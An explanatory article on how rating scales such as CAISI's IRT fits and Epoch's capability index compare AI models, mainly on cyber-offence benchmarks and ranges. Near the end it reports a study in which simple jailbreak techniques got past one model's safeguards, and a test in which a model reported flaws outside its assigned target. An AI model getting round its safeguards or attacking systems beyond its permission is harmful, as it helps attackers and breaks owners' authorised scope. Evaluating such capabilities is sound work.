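For its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a second IRT model to cyber results alone. This is the one to use for comparing models' security skills. It draws on four benchmarks:

- CTF-Archive, the set of 285 CTF tasks.
- ExploitBench, with its 41 flaws in the V8 engine.
- Cybench, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as 40 professional-level tasks from four CTF competitions.
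- CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with known flaws, according to Epoch AI.

CAISI treats the last two as historical benchmarks. Older models' results on them help place those models on the same scale as newer ones.

The overall fit also changed, using only 15 benchmarks, though it still covered 35 models. The benchmarks the report describes fall into four domains, which don't include abstract reasoning. Overall ratings from the July chart are therefore not directly comparable with the 800 or 1260 from May.

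In the two July fits, CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2 and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released about two months after GPT-5.2. CAISI published the cyber ratings only as points on a chart, so the exact gaps are not available.

The weights in the cyber fit could decide which model comes first. Claude Mythos Preview solved 65.6% of CTF-Archive and captured 57.2% of the available flags on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and 40.7%. Since both models took both tests, whichever has the higher weighted total would also get the higher 1PL rating from these two benchmarks. The total depends on what counts as a task:

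| Weighting | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each CTF task and each V8 flaw counts once | 64.5% | 66.8% |
| The two benchmarks count equally | 61.4% | 55.6% |
| Each CTF task and each ExploitBench flag counts once | 59.7% | 49.7% |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, but Mythos Preview is clearly ahead in the other two. CAISI describes no weights for its cyber fit. It also doesn't explain how a rating method based on success and failure handles ExploitBench, where each of the 41 flaws has 16 flags and a model can capture only some of them. A fit could count half the flags as half a success, as chess does with a draw, or count each flag as a separate task. Counting flags separately would not suit the usual assumption that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known, because a model that can run arbitrary programs has normally passed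 the earlier stages too.

In the July assessment of Kimi K3, the most extreme use of the method, UK AISI and CAISI estimated the model's cyber rating from ExploitBench alone, and gave it a wider confidence interval for that reason. This is possible because the ExploitBench tasks already have difficulties on the common scale. But it assumes that skill at writing browser exploits predicts skill at all the other tasks in the fit. GPT-5.5's results give reason to doubt this, since it trails Mythos Preview by 16 percentage points on ExploitBench but leads it by five on CTF-Archive. Kimi K3's attempts on the cyber range The Last Ones did not count towards its rating.

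### What CAISI has not explained

In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to release a more in-depth account of its method "in the near future", but none seems to have appeared by late November. The July report has a short appendix that repeats the 1PL formula and explains the trend lines, and the note on Kimi K3 refers readers to the earlier reports. The center's newest draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about the help AI systems give their users, not this method.

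Outsiders can follow the formula, but they can't reproduce the ratings without each model's result on each task, the treatment of partial scores, the method for calculating the intervals, and the constant that CAISI adds to bring the ratings into their familiar range. The constant cancels out of every gap, but the other omissions could all change a gap or its margin of error.

In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation by researchers from CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. According to the research lab Future Ethics, the report's core advice is that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions and sometimes report the results of several models. CAISI has chosen an explicit model but has not followed all of this advice. More disclosure would be particularly useful because AI benchmarks have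 fewer test-takers and far more questions than the exams IRT was made for. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that this can make the estimates less reliable.

### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) looks similar to CAISI's overall rating, but Epoch builds it from whole benchmark scores, such as 71% on a test, rather than successes and failures on single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources, where the test setup often varied from model to model. CAISI, by contrast, controlled token budgets and agent scaffolds in its evaluations.

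The formula has an extra term:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The new term, α, is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of capability. Scores climb more slowly when the tasks range from very easy to very hard.

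Ho and colleagues found the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. Epoch has since changed the fitting method, and the index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope, and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, since scores near the extremes are little help in estimating its capability.

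Epoch leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1.

### Why ECI points are not Elo points

In the 1PL model, the zero point is arbitrary but the unit is fixed, because one logit always multiplies the odds by the same amount. The ECI's unit is also arbitrary because, as Ho and colleagues explain, doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

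A given gap in ECI points therefore doesn't always convert to the same odds. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and the abstract puzzle set ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| Change | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Any task on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 ECI | about 13 ECI | about 482 Elo |
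| Effect of 10 ECI points on the odds | 2.2 times | 8.2 times | not applicable |

The slopes also affect which results lead to a high rating. Under the 1PL model with equal weights, a model's rating depends only on its number of successes. In the ECI, it also matters which benchmarks the good scores come from, because a steep benchmark near a model's own level influences its rating more than a shallow one.

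The two scales also space the models differently, and converting units would not remove the difference. CAISI rates Opus 4.6 at 999, about halfway between GPT-5.4 mini at 749 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. In a 2026 table from Epoch AI, the ECI values are 148.7 for GPT-5.4 mini, 155.3 for Opus 4.6 and 158.2 for GPT-5.5, so Opus 4.6 is more than two thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest. Epoch's intervals are about 10 points wide and all three overlap, so some of the difference may be noise. The choice of benchmarks is another likely cause, especially since the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests.

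### The Cyber ECI

Epoch AI built a separate index for security in June 2026 to find out whether Claude Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic claimed. It gathered about fifteen sets of cyber benchmarks, including AISI's CTF tasks and cyber ranges, Cybench, ExploitBench and OpenAI's internal ranges. Most test exploit writing, but Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests defence by asking models to write rules that detect attacks, which none of the four benchmarks in CAISI's cyber fit does.

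According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch first refits the general index by least squares with 34 cyber benchmarks added. That number matches the fifteen or so sets if AISI's four CTF levels and OpenAI's 15 ranges are each counted as separate benchmarks. Epoch then freezes the difficulty and slope of every benchmark and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

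The rescaling makes a model's Cyber ECI comparable with its general ECI. If a model has a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it performs on security tests as Epoch would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. But the rescaling also forces the two indices to rise at the same overall pace, so we can't use them to tell whether models are improving faster at hacking than at other things. CAISI's cyber fit doesn't have this problem, because its unit is a fixed change in the odds.

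Epoch AI takes its cyber scores mostly from public leaderboards, developers' reports and published charts, and must make them comparable. Some scores count a single attempt at each task, while those from OpenAI's cyber ranges count a success if any of 16 attempts works. Other benchmarks contain tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws, but its creators told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of them allow an attacker to run arbitrary code. Epoch therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploits 292 of the flaws gets 50% instead of 33%. Epoch reports that its results barely change for any ceiling of 50% or more.

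## What does a gap of a given number of points mean?

If the 1PL model holds, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro means its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. How much this raises the chance of success depends on DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving that task.

Suppose DeepSeek's model, which is rated 800, has a 1% chance of solving a very hard task. That is odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Multiplying by 14.1 gives odds of 0.143, and dividing 0.143 by 1.143 turns them back into a chance of about 12%. The same steps for easier tasks give these results:

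| Task's difficulty rating | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1% | 12% | 11 percentage points |
| 800 | 50% | 93% | 43 percentage points |
| 418 | 90% | 99% | 9 percentage points |

For two models 460 points apart, the difference in their chances of solving a task is largest when the task's rating is halfway between theirs. The lower-rated model then has a 21% chance and the higher-rated model a 79% chance, a difference of 58 percentage points.

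Results from the cyber range The Last Ones give an example of a gap of this size. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. Going from one in ten to six in ten multiplies the odds of success by 13.5, which corresponds to 452 points, and going from one to seven corresponds to 529 points. These numbers are only an illustration, because that one additional success changes the gap by 77 points.

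The chances in the table describe a group of equally hard tasks rather than repeated attempts at one task. A model with a 50% chance might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the others. An attacker who retries a failed task therefore can't count on another 50% chance.

### Ten times the odds is not ten times the chance

A gap of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. A chart caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* wrongly describes it as "a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task". For a model that solves half its tasks, a tenfold jump in probability would mean an impossible 500% chance.

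A 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, but it multiplies the probability by less. It raises a 20% chance to 71%, which is 3.6 times as high, and a 50% chance to 91%, which is less than twice as high. Odds and probability are easy to confuse because they are almost equal when success is rare. For example, 400 points raise a 1% chance to 9%, which is nearly a tenfold increase.

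For tasks a model usually solves, a 400-point increase in rating cuts the chance of failure about tenfold. For example, a 90% chance of success rises to about 99%, so failures drop from one in ten to about one in ninety.

### The gaps that single benchmarks imply

The formula also works backwards. If two models' scores on a benchmark were their chances of solving each of its tasks, the gap between them would be

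400 × log₁₀(odds of the higher score / odds of the lower score)

On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, or odds of 2.45, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, or odds of 0.47. GPT-5.5's odds are 5.2 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, which implies a rating gap of 286 points.

CAISI did not publish gaps for individual benchmarks. The gaps below come from applying this formula to CAISI's scores, first to the whole percentages it published in May 2026 and then to the one-decimal figures it published in July.

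| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap from May scores | Gap from July scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (imputed) | 286 | 282 |
| PortBench | 78% | 44% | 262 | 263 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 46% | 258 | not published |
| SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 246 | 213 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 170 | 141 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 70 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 48 | 53 |
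| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | no finite value | no finite value |

When scores are near 100%, rounding alone can change a gap by around 30 points, as it does for SMT 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. OTIS-AIME has no finite gap because a perfect score means infinite odds. The PortBench figure is only a rough equivalent because a model can get partial credit for a program that passes some of the hidden tests.

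Every finite gap in the table is well below 460 points, and so is the gap implied by the average scores. With equal weight for each of the five domains, GPT-5.5 averages 83% and DeepSeek's model 63%, which implies a gap of 183 points.

### Why averages shrink a gap

A benchmark score is an average over tasks of different difficulty, and this makes a gap look smaller than it is.

Suppose half the tasks on a test are rated 3 logits (521 points) below a model and the other half 3 logits above it. The model solves 95% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones, so it scores 50%. A second model, rated 460 points higher than the first, has 14 times the odds of solving each task. It solves nearly all the easy tasks and 41% of the hard ones, so it scores about 70%. Calculating the gap from the two overall scores alone would give 151 points instead of 460.

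The stronger model has little to gain on the easy half, where the weaker one already succeeds almost every time. On the hard half, even 14 times the weaker model's odds are not enough to solve most of the tasks. How much of the gap disappears depends on how far apart the easy and hard tasks are:

| Half the tasks easier, half harder, by | Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Apparent gap |
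|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 93% | 460 |
| 174 points (1 logit) | 50% | 91% | 395 |
| 347 points (2 logits) | 50% | 82% | 268 |
| 521 points (3 logits) | 50% | 70% | 151 |

If the 1PL model is right, mixing tasks of different difficulty can only shrink the gap computed from overall scores, apart from chance variation. CAISI's fit avoids this shrinkage because it estimates a difficulty for each task and compares the models task by task. A fitted gap of 460 points is therefore compatible with smaller gaps on all the benchmarks used in the fit.

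This also means that a published gap and one model's score on a test aren't enough to predict another model's score. The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, so predicting the score on a whole test would also require knowing the difficulty of every task in it. For example, DeepSeek scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Multiplying the odds for that score by 14 would predict 87% for GPT-5.5, which scored 71%.

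### When one ability is not enough

The other possible explanation is that GPT-5.5's advantage really varies by subject. It might have 14 times DeepSeek's odds on some kinds of task and only 1.5 times on others. The 460 points would then be a compromise between different gaps and wrong for most individual tests.

This would explain why the implied gaps are so uneven, but not why they all fall below 460, since a compromise should lie between the smallest and largest gaps. Shrinkage could explain both, if the difficulties are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others. The published table isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations, and it covers only nine of the 16 benchmarks in the fit.

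Results for individual tasks would help show which explanation fits better. Suppose both models had attempted all 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and GPT-5.5 had solved 71% and DeepSeek's model 32%. If the true gap on these tasks is 460 points, the tasks that only GPT-5.5 solved should outnumber those that only DeepSeek's model solved by 14 to 1, or about 120 to 8. If the tasks are all equally hard and the true gap is 286 points, the ratio should be about 5 to 1, or 138 to 26. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only a subset of the tasks, so the real counts would be smaller, but the ratio would still be informative.

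Other models provide better evidence that security is more than one ability. Shrinkage can reduce the gap between two models but can't reverse their order, because both face the same mixture of tasks. Yet the scores in CAISI's July report imply that Claude Mythos Preview is 116 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and 39 points behind it on CTF-Archive. The 39-point deficit is within the margin of error, but if Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench held for all security tasks, it should also have been clearly ahead on CTF-Archive.

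The same two tests give different answers about how far GLM-5.2 is behind:

| Model compared with GLM-5.2 | Implied lead on ExploitBench | Implied lead on CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 276 | 188 |
| GPT-5.5 | 161 | 227 |

The ExploitBench figures are looser than the others because they treat each captured flag as a separate success.

Longer attacks may need another kind of skill. UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which test specific cyber skills, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. Range results are therefore useful alongside a rating for judging how well a model can carry out a whole intrusion.

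### Why ratings from different reports can't be subtracted

If rating lists differed only in their zero points, a reader could align two lists using a model that appears in both. If that model had 900 points on the first list and 1000 on the second, adding 100 points to every rating on the first would put the two lists on the same scale.

This doesn't work when the tasks have changed, because the gaps change too. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of its July report. Leaving it out of the simple averages above reduces the implied gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 183 points to 163. The effect on CAISI's fitted ratings could be larger or smaller. Even if the tasks stay the same, adding new models to a fit can change the estimated task difficulties and therefore the gaps between the older models.

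The test may also be run differently from one report to the next. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 and 24% in the assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July. The Decoder gives the second score as 24.4%. The 3-percentage-point rise is more than three times the standard error of the first score, and neither document explains it. Treating the two scores as comparable would make GLM-5.2's rating about 30 rating points higher in the second report than in the first.

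Counting success differently can have a much larger effect. Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the flags on ExploitBench in CAISI's test. Anthropic ran the same benchmark but counted complete exploits, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, or 14% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The two results are about 370 points apart. It makes more sense to compare models within Anthropic's test, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, about 23 points behind Mythos Preview.

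Sometimes the models even face different scenarios. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The formula would turn these results into a gap of 591 points. But Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* notes that the tests were not identical, so the gap might be partly due to GLM-5.3 facing harder scenarios.

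Comparisons with indices that don't use the Elo scale can also mislead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, on which the gap between American and Chinese models grows, with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which it stays roughly constant. The article presents the two as conflicting and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, but part of the difference could come from the different units they use.

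Suppose two models score 50% and 60% on a test, and their successors score 85% and 95%. The gap is 10 percentage points both times, so an index based on average scores would show it as steady, but on an Elo-style scale it grows from 70 points to 210. The two measures also use different benchmarks, so the difference in units may not fully explain why they disagree.

The Artificial Analysis index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Artificial Analysis recently changed its method, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added. A reader who compared gaps from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new method for a decline in Chinese models' relative performance.

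### Skill, danger and usefulness

GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but this doesn't make it 14 times as skilled. Skill has no natural unit, and the multiple depends on what you count. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 12 times as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro on the hardest tasks in the first table, but 1.1 times as often on the easiest.

A gap in points is also a poor measure of how much more dangerous one model is than another. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, which implies a 67-point lead for Kimi K3. But The Decoder reports that neither model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, an implied lead of about 330 points over Kimi K3, and achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41.

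The danger a model poses also depends on which version an attacker can use. CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so their ratings describe versions the public can't normally use. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. Still, the result shows how a lower-rated model could be more useful to an attacker than a higher-rated one that refuses to help.

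For legitimate users, price may matter more than a few hundred points. DeepSeek V4 Pro is rated slightly above GPT-5.4 mini, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks used to compare their costs. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini.

A test by the Israeli security company A Security found a much larger difference in cost. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the company planted flaws in specially built web applications and ran seven models inside its own four-agent system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. It cost $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. These figures leave out several parts of a full scan, and another company's system might produce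 a different ranking.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheapest model, also reported flaws outside its assigned target on at least 4.5% of the leads it investigated, compared with less than 2.5% for the other models. A success rate would not measure this drawback. An attacker might not mind it, but a company that hires someone to test its network needs the model to stay within the systems it has permission to attack.

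## What happens when models that tie on public benchmarks take harder or private tests?

In most published cases, the models' scores differ on the harder or private test, and the open-weight model usually scores lower. There are exceptions, and some of the widest gaps come from tests that anyone can download.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

According to DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro is about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In CAISI's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which is about six months older than those two models.

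These conclusions come from different sets of benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which ones to report, and a developer can make a model look strong using only accurate numbers by leaving out the tests on which it did badly. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing the results. The suite still isn't neutral, because someone decided that a fifth of the overall rating should come from abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by more percentage points than anywhere else.

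CAISI illustrates the disagreement with two charts, one of benchmarks from DeepSeek's report and one of tests from CAISI's own suite on which V4 Pro lags. The pre-commitment covers the whole suite, so the second chart is also a selection, and the full results are a fairer guide. The table below compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 because CAISI published no scores for the full GPT-5.4. The last column applies the formula from the previous section to each pair of scores.

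| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Implied lead for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | 120 |
| PortBench | Private | 60% | 44% | 112 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 46% | 32% (imputed) | 103 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 79% | 74% | 48 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 91% | 90% | 20 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 72% | 74% | −18 |
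| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 95% | 96% | −41 |
| SMT 2025 | Public | 94% | 96% | −74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 92% | 97% | −180 |

Opus 4.6 has an implied lead of more than 100 points on three tests: PortBench, the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI treats the first two as uncontaminated, but CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and the lead there is almost as large. Neither model scores above 63% on any of the three, which leaves plenty of room for a difference to appear. Both models are close to the ceiling on the mathematics tests, and the 180-point gap on OTIS-AIME comes from only one or two questions.

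A faulty installation could also have produced low scores. To check for this, CAISI ran V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. That makes a faulty installation less likely, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so a matching score doesn't prove that V4 Pro's tools were working properly in the hacking and programming tasks.

### GLM-5.2 and a claim about coding

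In June 2026 Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar amounts of text. Z.ai also called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but did not agree that it was close to Opus 4.8.

CAISI's evidence came partly from PortBench, its private test in which a model rewrites command-line programs. CAISI runs hidden test cases on the new version and measures the percentage it passes. The model can read the original code, which shows exactly what the program should do. The hard part is reproducing all of that behaviour, including cases the model may not have checked.

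The tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, the public alternative, are smaller because most of the program already exists and works. CAISI's version has 489 real problems from 12 popular code repositories. A model receives the repository and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that the relevant tests pass.

GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. That difference of 19 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 also scored slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 43.8%.

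It would be easy to conclude that the private test exposed a weakness that the public one had hidden. That is only partly right, as the implied gaps show:

| Model compared with GLM-5.2 | Implied lead on SWE-Bench Verified | Implied lead on PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 37 | 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 138 | 134 |

The scores for Opus 4.6 come from CAISI's May evaluation and the others from July, so its row is a little less reliable. Against Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 looks nearly level on the public test and well behind on the private one. Against Opus 4.8, the model in Z.ai's claim, it was already behind on the public test, by about as many points as on the private one. Running the public benchmark on both models under the same conditions was enough to find that gap.

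GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.8 on every science and mathematics test except FrontierScience, where Opus 4.8 led by five percentage points. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond to Opus 4.8's 90.9%, and the two were within about two points of each other on all three mathematics tests.

Z.ai reported no cyber benchmark results, so it made no hacking claim for CAISI to contradict. In CAISI's cyber tests, Opus 4.8 beat Z.ai's model by 38.1% to 21.4% on ExploitBench, an implied lead of 142 Elo points, and by 48.4% to 39.3% on CTF-Archive, an implied lead of 64 points. Both benchmarks are public, yet the ExploitBench lead is slightly larger than the one on PortBench, which is private.

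### Kimi K3's exploits

Kimi K3 ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, which is based on votes. A week after the model's release in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment of how well it could attack software, in which it performed far below the leading American models.

Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, whose flags follow the stages of a real exploit. The stage just below arbitrary code execution is hijacking control flow, which means making the V8 engine jump to instructions the attacker chooses.

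Kimi K3 captured about a third of the flags, all from stages below arbitrary code execution. The percentage makes the model look closer to a working attack than it was, because an attacker who wants to take over a victim's browser gains little from a crash.

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. A score of zero has no finite equivalent in rating points, but it does allow a rough lower limit on the gap. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 41 flaws about one time in twenty, so a much higher rate for Kimi K3 is hard to believe. The leading models averaged 20 out of 41, about 440 points above a 7% success rate. That is a cautious estimate of how far Kimi K3 is behind on complete exploits, compared with the 330 points implied by the flags. Both figures are calculated as if the flaws were equally hard, which they surely aren't.

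### A 32-step attack

The other test in the Kimi K3 assessment was The Last Ones, a cyber range with four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to work through 32 steps in sequence. Unlike in a set of separate puzzles, where a model can fail one and still solve the next, it has to get past each obstacle or find a way around it, so one missing skill can end the attack.

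Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. One of Kimi K3's ten attempts completed the range, so the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. An attacker who can try ten times may care more about the one success than about the average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access.

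The assessment says it used both public and private benchmarks. It calls ExploitBench public, which leaves The Last Ones as the private benchmark, though AISI has published the range's general design.

AISI had already run GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same range, and it compared the results with a larger set of short tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of these tasks by the experience that a person would need:

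| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security work | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on puzzles at all four difficulty levels, although eight expert tasks are too few to rule out a modest gap. A gap did appear on The Last Ones, which is a longer attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled at about the level of Opus 4.5.

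DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern at a lower level of performance. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

A "harder" test can have more difficult steps or just more steps. The Last Ones has both, and AISI points out that one can't tell from the results whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't carry out a long plan. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than results on the 70 tasks, because it has only a few ranges.

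The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A noisy, careless model can still finish, so the range doesn't measure differences in stealth between models.

### When closed models separate

The same thing happens among American models. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive. The order was reversed on The Last Ones range, which UK AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

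Six against three is weak evidence that one model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. Better evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable came from AISI's other range, Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant. No model had solved it before Mythos Preview, which completed it in three of ten attempts.

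A much clearer separation came later in the year, between two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol led on The Last Ones in July 2026. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, looked only somewhat better on tests of single skills, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
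| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular notes that both models already did well on many of these tasks. On evasion (avoiding detection), the implied gap is just 7 points.

OpenAI concluded from public and private benchmarks and expert judgement that Astra was significantly stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test for the most serious level of cyber capability includes whether a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when it knows only the general goal. In December 2026, AISI published a result from a cyber range that comes close to that description.

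### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

According to Help Net Security, the network has three "forests" for corporate, management and research systems. A forest is a group of Windows machines and accounts with its own administrators, so controlling one doesn't automatically give control of the next. Staff log in through a single sign-on system, and the most powerful accounts have a dedicated workstation. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run security software.

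The model starts on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network but no login for the company's Windows domains. Its only instruction is to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use one in place of the password. AISI did not plant a route to the hash, so before the first success it had no proof that a model could obtain it.

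Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the range and expected every model released in 2026 to fail. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

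These results give only a minimum for the rating gap. A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 probably has a true success rate above 78%, because at that rate it would succeed every time in only about one set of 12 attempts in twenty. If AISI also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 attempts, the same reasoning would put its true rate probably below 22%. The difference between 22% and 78% is about 440 rating points, and the real gap could be far larger.

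But it would be a gap on one network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy tell us much less about security tasks in general than one run on each of twelve networks would. If the route to the goal depends on one trick that GPT-5.6 Sol never finds, the model will fail every time, even if it is nearly as good at everything else. AISI's account of the successful runs suggests that the difference involves broader skills. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

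The two Astra models now tie at 100%, but they again differ in time and cost, which a success-or-failure score doesn't measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long, and cost $429.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on. Several features of the network also made the attack easier.

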